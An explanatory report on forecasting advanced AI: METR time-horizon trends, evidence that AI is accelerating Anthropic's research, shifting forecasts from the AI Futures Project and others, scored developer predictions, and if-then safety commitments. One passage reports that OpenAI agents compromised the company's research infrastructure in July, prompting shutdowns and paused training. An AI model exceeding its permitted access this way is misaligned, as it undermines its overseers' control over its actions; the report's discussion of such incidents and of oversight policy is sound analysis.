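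Ajeya Cotra had tried a one-year forecast herself. In January 2026 the best model measured so far, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she chose 24 hours as her median and gave a 60 percent chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Within two months METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts "much too conservative". She couldn't tell how far off she was, though, because the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than her range for December.

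The required horizon is even less certain than the present one. One forecaster might think an automated researcher needs a horizon of one working year, because many research projects last about that long. Another might say three years, to cover the projects that make a researcher's career. The longer horizon takes another 1.6 doublings, which adds between 141 and 328 days to the forecast, and no benchmark can determine which horizon is right.

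The forecast also depends on the success rate required. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as four hours at 80 percent success, a quarter of its horizon at 50 percent. A manager who needs 80 percent success therefore has to wait for the horizon to double twice more. The table shows how these choices change the result.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Days, doubling every 89 | Days, doubling every 207 |
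|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, from 55 hours now | 1.6 | 143 | 332 |
| Working month, from 16 hours now | 3.4 | 301 | 700 |
| Working month, from 8.5 hours now | 4.3 | 382 | 889 |
| Working month, from 3 hours now | 5.8 | 516 | 1,200 |
| One working year, from 16 hours now | 7.0 | 620 | 1,442 |
| Three working years, from 16 hours now | 8.6 | 761 | 1,770 |

### From test tasks to real research

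Another difficulty is that models do much worse on real research than on tests, which is why one row starts from three hours. Test tasks usually have clear instructions and results that a program can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on its own research, estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of tasks needing two to four hours of human work. That suggests a horizon of around three hours, months after METR had measured at least 16 hours on its test suite. Success also varied widely by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to only 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

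Naam finds a still larger gap at 80 percent success. He puts the horizon for work inside the companies at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, having raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected part of this gap, because it measures a task by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

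A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, it would delay every real-world milestone by about 450 days at the fast doubling time and 1,040 at the slow one. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

OpenAI's other published figures look less discouraging. In March its agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 percent of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. A forecaster might reasonably give a much earlier date for an assistant whose failures a researcher can catch than for a replacement for the researcher.

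METR has tried to bring its tests closer to real research by adding longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

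Developers have quickly made models better at coding and mathematics because they can check solutions automatically and train models on the results. They can't do this as easily for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. An automated researcher would need to make such choices well, and nobody has measured a doubling time for that skill.

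### What METR found at Anthropic

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence so far that it may not. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, progress could keep getting faster.

METR's investigators had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of how much code Anthropic produced. They also interviewed about 15 key staff, according to the passages thezvi quotes. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

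The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR estimated that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of a doubled pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, also draws on nonpublic evidence and applies only to well-specified tasks.

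A milestone that was 24 months away at the old pace would be about 18 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice the pace, and 8 months at three times the pace. METR's estimate therefore brings the date forward by about six months or more, but leaves a range of about ten months.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and made few contributions fully autonomously.

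The estimate may be too high. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But if Anthropic automated more of its research, a forecast for 2027 based on the present pace would be too low. METR saw no significant shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident of this, though, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

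The same uncertainty affects the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, but its range extends well to either side, so even people with deep access can't be certain whether Anthropic has crossed it yet.

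### Could the acceleration compound?

Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, researchers have to improve algorithms more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the report or see its redacted parts, estimated that they would have to improve them two to three times as fast.

Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra used a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a formula from economics, and weighted both inputs equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. If compute is fixed, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raised the nine to about ten. On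 this estimate, a researcher at Anthropic does in one day what took about ten days before AI.

Better models would speed up the researchers further, and they would then produce better models sooner. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds in this way, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

If the pace of progress doubles and stays there, a milestone that was ten years away at the old pace arrives in five years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, the milestone arrives in about 26 months. For the milestone that was 24 months away, the same compounding shortens the wait only from 12 months to about nine. Forecasts of distant milestones therefore depend mostly on whether the acceleration continues, which is what METR was least able to establish.

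Cotra found it striking that staff at Anthropic reported a figure similar to hers, about 12 times. But METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because they came from quick, informal polls on Slack and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Answers from OpenAI's staff suggest a much smaller figure. When they were asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without, a factor of roughly 1.7. OpenAI has different models and asked a different question, so its result doesn't refute Cotra's, but it does show how poorly anyone can yet measure the quantity her argument depends on.

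Sceptics also dispute the cause of the speed-up. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with other leading developers, which a company can do only once. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only one such input, the growth of training compute. But if money rather than AI caused most of the speed-up, there is less reason to expect the speed-up to compound.

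The short horizons Naam reports are weaker evidence against the doubling itself. A researcher can work much faster with an assistant that often fails, if its work is quick to check. METR and Naam could both be right about the present, but they would still disagree about 2027, because progress without human researchers would require agents to succeed at long tasks unsupervised, which is still far off on Naam's figures.

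### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published its forecast revisions in unusual detail. In April 2025 it released AI 2027, a scenario in which coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the contributors on Astral Codex Ten, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

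Eight months later, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese commentary on the change, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own rough estimate was around 2030, according to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*. He added that the group's estimates had been later than 2027 even when it published the scenario.

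Then the forecast dates moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The largest change came in November, after METR's report. Eli Lifland, another member of the group, moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that could take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027.

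| When | Milestone | Date given | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | Early 2028 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coding, in the model | May 2031 | Three to five years later |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 | More than a year earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland's median | 2027 | About three years earlier |

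The rows mix several milestones and combine a model's output with personal judgments, so they don't form a single series. Still, the direction reversed within a year because METR reported a larger research speed-up from AI than the one in the original scenario, after the group had lowered the speed-up it expected in December 2025. Lifland and his colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of AI 2027. Kokotajlo had given benchmark progress like this a chance of about 4 percent, thezvi reports.

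Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something important, and this group published its reasons both times. But someone who had copied the December 2025 dates into a five-year plan would have had to rewrite the plan within eleven months.

Other groups' forecasts haven't changed in the same way. On Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, the median forecast for the first general AI system went from around 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median year for AGI was 2050. A separate group of superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, gave 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

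All three figures predate METR's report. They might have changed since, but one report is unlikely to close a gap of more than twenty years.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

The forecasters are partly answering different questions. Lifland's Superhuman AI Researcher needs to excel only at AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The stricter of two Metaculus questions also requires the system to assemble a model car, which depends on progress in robotics.

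We can estimate the effect of definitions by comparing forecasts that the same people made for different milestones. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and general AI in October 2032, about four years apart. The AI Futures Project's December model put automated coding and superintelligence about three years apart. If these cases are typical, a change of definition explains a gap of a few years between two forecasts, but not a gap of two decades.

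A closer comparison gives a similar result. In November the AI Futures Project also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work and so roughly matches the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. Its members put the chance of this before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. The institute's experts gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2100, and their median of 2050 assumes that it does. This implies about a 40 percent chance by 2050, half of the 80 percent. The two groups therefore give similar chances to similar systems, but over about one year for the AI Futures Project and 24 years for the institute. Most of that difference is about how AI will progress, especially whether the recent acceleration will compound.

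Conditions can matter as much as definitions, and readers overlook them more easily. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A headline that gives only the year omits this assumption, even though Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown two months earlier. Thezvi, who broadly shares the group's concerns, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. But he would be surprised if nobody had tried to slow down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Summarizing his view as a prediction of 2028 would leave out the condition that nobody tries to slow down.

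### Forecasting a date and choosing one

A developer can change the date it is trying to forecast by hiring researchers, buying computing power or letting its staff use more AI. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. If Imas and Garicano are right about spending, decisions like these explain a good part of recent progress, and the date of the next milestone depends on how much money developers can raise.

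A developer can also choose to wait, as OpenAI did when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor safety tests. If a developer is working at twice its old pace, a milestone that was 24 months away is now 12 months away, but it would be 24 months away again if the developer agreed to return to the old pace. The developer could honestly give either date, depending on whether it was forecasting what would happen if it continued as it is or if it kept its promise to slow down.

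Developers have begun to discuss setting the pace of AI progress. *AI #197* (thezvi) covers early-December news that includes a second essay by Amodei on pacing AI development and a proposal from OpenAI to track the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If companies agreed on a maximum rate of improvement in such a measure, the agreement would roughly determine when a capability arrives. Outsiders would then need to forecast whether the companies would keep the agreement.

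A developer's target date is hard to compare with an outsider's forecast because the developer can act to meet it. If OpenAI falls behind on its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, it can move people and computing power from other projects. Meeting the target would show that OpenAI was determined and able to do it, but not that its original estimate was good. OpenAI also says its reports on research acceleration "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI", or recursive self-improvement. The target therefore leaves open how much autonomy OpenAI would give such a researcher.

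An outside forecaster has to predict the technology and the decisions of developers, governments and investors. Insiders have an advantage because they know their own company's plans, but they can lose it when a safety incident or a competitor's launch changes those plans.

### Does inside information help?

In 2026, inside information helped answer one question, how fast capabilities were already improving. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. In September, Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and it raised this to 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 document. METR's estimate, which included the unreleased models, was 1.9.

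It helped much less with the causes. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them.

Anthropic's own figures show why capability milestones are hard to forecast. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By October, according to The Indian Express, staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet the capability index was rising only about twice as fast as before. An employee who relied on personal experience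 or the volume of code could easily expect a milestone far sooner than the index supports.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because it was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence. This included stronger evidence from outside Anthropic, namely METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

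Insiders may also share assumptions that their data doesn't test. People who expect rapid progress are probably more likely to join an AI company, and once there they see its best results every day. This could make them more confident but no more accurate. Testing this would require comparing insiders' and outsiders' forecasts of the same events, made at the same time.

A developer's short-range forecasts probably deserve more weight than its long-range ones. Anthropic's researchers can test a model months before the public sees it, so they should know more than outsiders about what Claude will be able to do next spring. To forecast an automated researcher in 2028, they also have to guess whether the acceleration in AI progress will compound, how much judgment the work requires, and whether their own company will decide to slow down.

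## How have the dates that developers gave turned out?

Few of the dates AI developers have given were precise enough to check, and when one arrived, often only the developer could judge the result. OpenAI's targets for automating its own research are the best-documented case. The company announced the first target eleven months ahead, later explained what it had meant, and published some of the data it used to judge the result.

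### OpenAI's research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that the company might "totally fail", but didn't include in that warning how likely he thought success was. He published the goals anyway because he thought the potential impacts were so large that openness was in the public interest.

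On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that take a person a few days, so OpenAI didn't shorten the tasks at the last minute before the verdict. But this definition used "under human direction" instead of "autonomous", and it didn't mention the hundreds of thousands of chips.

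Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the qualifiers matter a lot. The tasks are well defined, a person steers, and the work lasts days rather than months. OpenAI could fairly reply that human interns also get well-defined tasks and a supervisor. Still, someone who read the target in October 2025 and focused more on "automated" than on "intern" would have expected a more independent system.

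A bigger problem with the definition is that OpenAI didn't specify how many tasks the system must complete, how often a person may step in, or how good the results must be. A system that "can" do a few days' research might succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten.

Most of the published evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's staff use agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, agents in the research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000.

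The figure of 3.1 counts the time OpenAI's agents spent working. A researcher who leaves six agents running for four hours has logged three agent-workdays, whether or not the agents solved the problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread the figure as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people work. eWeek reads it more cautiously, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, which doesn't tell us how many researchers they could replace.

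Some of the other evidence relates more directly to results. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company notes that its computing power had also grown. They also posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels. Success rates on the tasks they gave to agents generally rose between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether the tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

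The worst figure is how often people intervened: over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. In its November update, OpenAI put the success rate for tasks of that length at 35 percent in October. If agents still needed help about as often then, they completed fewer than 18 percent of such tasks unaided. These tasks would take a person at most one working day, and tasks that take a few days are presumably harder.

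None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate. It is hard to think of a likely result in September 2026 that would have forced the company to declare failure. Gear Live mainly complained that OpenAI had graded its own work. Some readers may not have noticed this, because headlines such as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* presented the company's verdict as fact. But the article itself reports the intervention rate, and critics could make most of these points only because OpenAI had published the data.

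OpenAI also met the date after a disrupted summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In August it restricted work on Astra, its strongest model, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Staff moved capacity to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. Since researchers could carry on with other work, the restrictions are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up a public target for safety.

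The March 2028 target could be harder to grade because descriptions of the system differ. Kahn expects it to set its own research questions and need less human input. Heaven reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". In September, OpenAI described an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision", and a much less independent system could meet that description.

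On the day OpenAI said it had met the first target, Pachocki published an essay in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. If OpenAI joined one, missing the March 2028 target might be the responsible outcome, but it would still count as a failure.

### Five other dated statements

Company leaders gave dates for years before OpenAI set its targets. The five statements below are well known and specific enough to compare with what happened.

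| Who and when | Words | Due | Position in December 2026 | Who has judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 | Missed | No agreed judge |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | "solve this problem within four years", meaning the alignment of superintelligence | July 2027 | Not yet due, but unsolved | OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei, July 2023 | A substantial risk that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" for biological attacks in two to three years | July 2025 to July 2026 | Broadly right | Anthropic |
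| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human", probably the next year or within two | April 2026 at the latest | Missed | No agreed judge |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Disputed | Amodei, for Anthropic and some other companies |

Musk's dates are the clearest misses. In September 2026 OpenAI's staff still had to choose the company's research priorities, and METR found that Anthropic's AI made few research contributions fully autonomously. A system smarter than the smartest human should be able to do more than that, although some models exceed people at particular tasks, including, according to Pachocki, breaking into computer systems. Musk made his second prediction almost four years after his first but moved the deadline back by only about nine months. He never attached a test to either date,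 so a defender could still argue that the predictions came true.

Amodei's prediction about code is harder to score because he didn't specify whose code he meant. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and his audience could easily have taken him to mean code in general, which nobody measures. In October 2025 he said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

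Ten months later, in August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This phrase is less exact than the earlier one and could mean 70 percent or 95 percent. It only weakly matches the second half of Amodei's prediction, that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months, or by March 2026. Anthropic probably also uses AI for coding more than most companies do, so the prediction almost certainly failed for the software industry as a whole. Still, it described where coding was heading better than many people expected at the time.

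OpenAI's alignment goal was for safety research to find out how to keep AI systems that are much smarter than people acting as people intend. The company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured when it made the promise. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, more than three years before the deadline.

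Seven months remain, but OpenAI wrote in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing at full speed for much longer. OpenAI could still find a solution by July 2027, perhaps with the help of automated researchers, but little in its public statements suggests that it expects to.

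Amodei's most accurate forecast was a warning he gave the US Senate in July 2023. He said AI could then supply only some of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and not reliably. Extrapolating from existing systems, he saw a substantial risk that AI could supply the rest within two to three years. In May 2025 Anthropic began to apply its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that a new model would significantly help people make such weapons. It has since concluded that its most powerful models can significantly help people with basic technical training make them.

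This is a success for a date based on a trend, though Amodei's own company made the judgement. "Significantly help" is also a lower standard than supplying every missing piece, and nobody can safely test the claim to the point of building a working weapon.

The table omits Amodei's statement that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" because it gives no latest date, so no outcome could prove it wrong.

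### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

People can't check a date until they agree on whether the event has happened. In 2026, even outsiders with unusually good access to Anthropic's data couldn't establish whether or when the company had crossed one of its own thresholds.

The threshold is the early warning for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as two years of progress in one year. Anthropic gave no date for reaching the threshold, but plans to have taken serious steps by then to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. If the company is late to recognise that it has crossed the threshold, these protections may be late too.

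Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated the threshold, which the company didn't believe it had reached. According to Benzinga, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but not yet doubling its speed.

Cotra's summary of the threshold uses a different comparison, between today's pace and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The two comparisons can give different answers about whether the threshold has been met. Suppose the old pace was 1 and today's is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, as METR roughly estimated for October. Without AI, today's pace would be 1.2, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is clearly below two, even though the pace has doubled.

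The public and private versions of the report also gave readers different impressions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to 80,000 Hours, METR, which saw a private version and other internal data, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or, say, 1.3. This helps to explain METR's complaint that the public report understated the acceleration.

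In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that the company had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR could hardly have been more definite, because its autumn estimate of the acceleration in the capability index had a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, but a policy with a single cut-off has to treat the two numbers differently.

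In *Anthropic Risk Report*, written in August before METR's review, thezvi welcomed the amount of new and sometimes alarming information in the 186-page document, with the proviso "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The missing number was the one readers most needed to judge how close the company was to its threshold, though its absence wasn't evidence of a catastrophe.

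METR had also challenged Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In May, METR published its original review and an updated one, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Outside review can thus change what a company publishes. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it still depends on the cooperation of AI companies, which have given it access to their models and free use of them.

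Others doubt that the pace has doubled. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly every version still gave a factor of about two. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, examined public data expecting to cast doubt on the result, but ended up convinced. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but outsiders can't weigh the redacted evidence, and Ord's objection to the public evidence remains reasonable.

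Anthropic has since moved towards METR's view. According to 80,000 Hours, in its latest filing for the share sale it went beyond "may imminently meet" and wrote that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It hadn't said what it would do, only that it was evaluating the implications. On 5 November, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy.

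Anthropic may therefore have crossed the threshold by mid-July, as METR finds plausible, or in the autumn. If Ord's estimate is right and applies to this threshold, Anthropic still hadn't crossed it by October. If Anthropic had predicted in 2025 that it would reach the threshold by September 2026, nobody could now say with confidence whether the prediction was right.

### What so short a record can show

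Five of the six dated statements have come due, including the one about OpenAI's research intern. Two of the five came true, if we accept the companies' own verdicts on the intern and the biological risk and count Amodei's prediction about code as a miss. Even if these five were a random sample of developers' predictions, two successes out of five would be consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere between about 5 and 85 percent.

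These five predictions are not a random sample. People remember Musk's partly because they were bold and partly because they failed, and companies have good reason to publicise a target they have met. A fair sample would also include developers' internal forecasts, which outsiders rarely see, and the many modest predictions that journalists didn't think worth reporting. The five also aren't independent, because they all depended on the same technology. A year of slower progress in language models would probably have made several of them wrong.

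The record can't show whether developers are well calibrated, because none of the six statements came with a probability. It also gives little reason to trust more distant dates, such as one for AGI. OpenAI set its intern target only eleven months ahead and could put its own staff and computing power behind it. Anthropic's security deadlines were also near-term goals that the company could work toward with its own resources, and it has mostly met them or moved them by a few months.

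Hype does not seem to explain all of developers' errors, though it is commonly thought to. Musk's predictions were too early, and so was Amodei's prediction about code on most readings. But in August, Anthropic gave the public a lower estimate of how much its research was already speeding up than METR later found, even though it was preparing to sell shares and a higher number might have impressed investors.

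In both successes, the company that made the prediction also judged it. In Musk's two misses, anyone could see that the event hadn't happened. Companies may judge their own predictions generously, or they may be better at predicting things they can measure and influence. We can't tell which from these cases, because none of the six statements came with a test that an outsider could have run on the due date.

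## What is lost when a roadmap has no dates?

Readers of an undated roadmap can still learn the order in which a developer expects to reach milestones, how it defines each one and what it considers important. How much they lose without dates depends mainly on how long they need to prepare.

### What readers can still learn

In 2024, OpenAI's leaders showed staff five levels that outlined the company's plans and provided a way to measure progress. A software firm could use the levels to decide what to build without knowing what year OpenAI expected to reach each one.

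A safety policy shows which risks a developer fears. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets risk thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of machine-learning research, but it doesn't rank them by when the company expects to reach them.

OpenAI's scale implies an order, but critics have argued since the press first reported it that the five levels are different applications of AI rather than increasing amounts of ability. Many people work competently without supervision but couldn't solve a doctoral-level problem, so an AI system may not need Level 2 skills to be a useful Level 3 agent. Grocery stores and taxi companies often run well without inventors, so AI systems could do the work of an organization (Level 5) before any of them invented something (Level 4). Agents also fail partly because of the software around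 the model, so better software could help developers reach one level sooner without helping with the next.

The criticism is less convincing for the early levels than for the later ones, because reasoning models did arrive before agents came into wide use. But a labour ministry that waited for AI inventors before preparing for AI-run companies might get no warning.

Definitions can also go out of date. On its *Frontier Safety* page, Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The latest adds "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear below the main thresholds. Anyone who planned around the first version would have had to check after each of the three revisions whether the thresholds still meant the same thing.

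### The case for doing without dates

Some supporters of undated thresholds consider the lack of dates an advantage. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes that developers promise to have particular safeguards ready if a model has a particular capability, and to delay its release or further development if those safeguards aren't ready.

In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model could offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them, because a thief could remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that couldn't meet both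 conditions shouldn't even store the model.

People who disagree about timing can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability within a year will expect the commitment to produce safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive will expect to fund little more than tests. METR's policy director, Painter (2025), also says in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that such policies let companies "sidestep that debate" and discuss specific threats. This is an advantage when respected forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, because negotiators who had to agree on a year first might never get to the safeguards.

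An if-then commitment also works better when the forecast is wrong. If a law requires a safeguard by January 2029 and the capability arrives in 2027, the requirement takes effect two years late. If the capability arrives in 2035, companies have paid for six years of protection they didn't need.

A developer still needs a forecast to keep its promise. Karnofsky imagines a company that expects a dangerous capability "in N years" and hires enough people to have the safeguards ready by then.

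Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Whether his argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it, but AI companies have an obvious reason to like rules that place few burdens on them until later.

### How testing is meant to give warning

An if-then commitment works only if the developer notices the capability in time. A direct test is often impossible, since nobody can ask novices to make and release a real weapon. Most testers therefore use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. If a model does badly on those, it probably can't guide someone through the whole process. Karnofsky also suggests a "buffer", where the developer acts when tests show the capability is fairly near.

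Google DeepMind has both features in its current policy. Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it runs "early warning evaluations," in which testers try to give the model enough tools and computing power to show what people could later build with it. The company also sets an alert for each of its main risk thresholds, which is supposed to go off if a model might reach that threshold before the next full assessment.

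When a model sets off an alert, the company's staff, with outside experts if needed, judge how close the model is to the main threshold and plan a response. If they decide that the capability is still distant and the risk acceptable, they may adjust the alert threshold instead.

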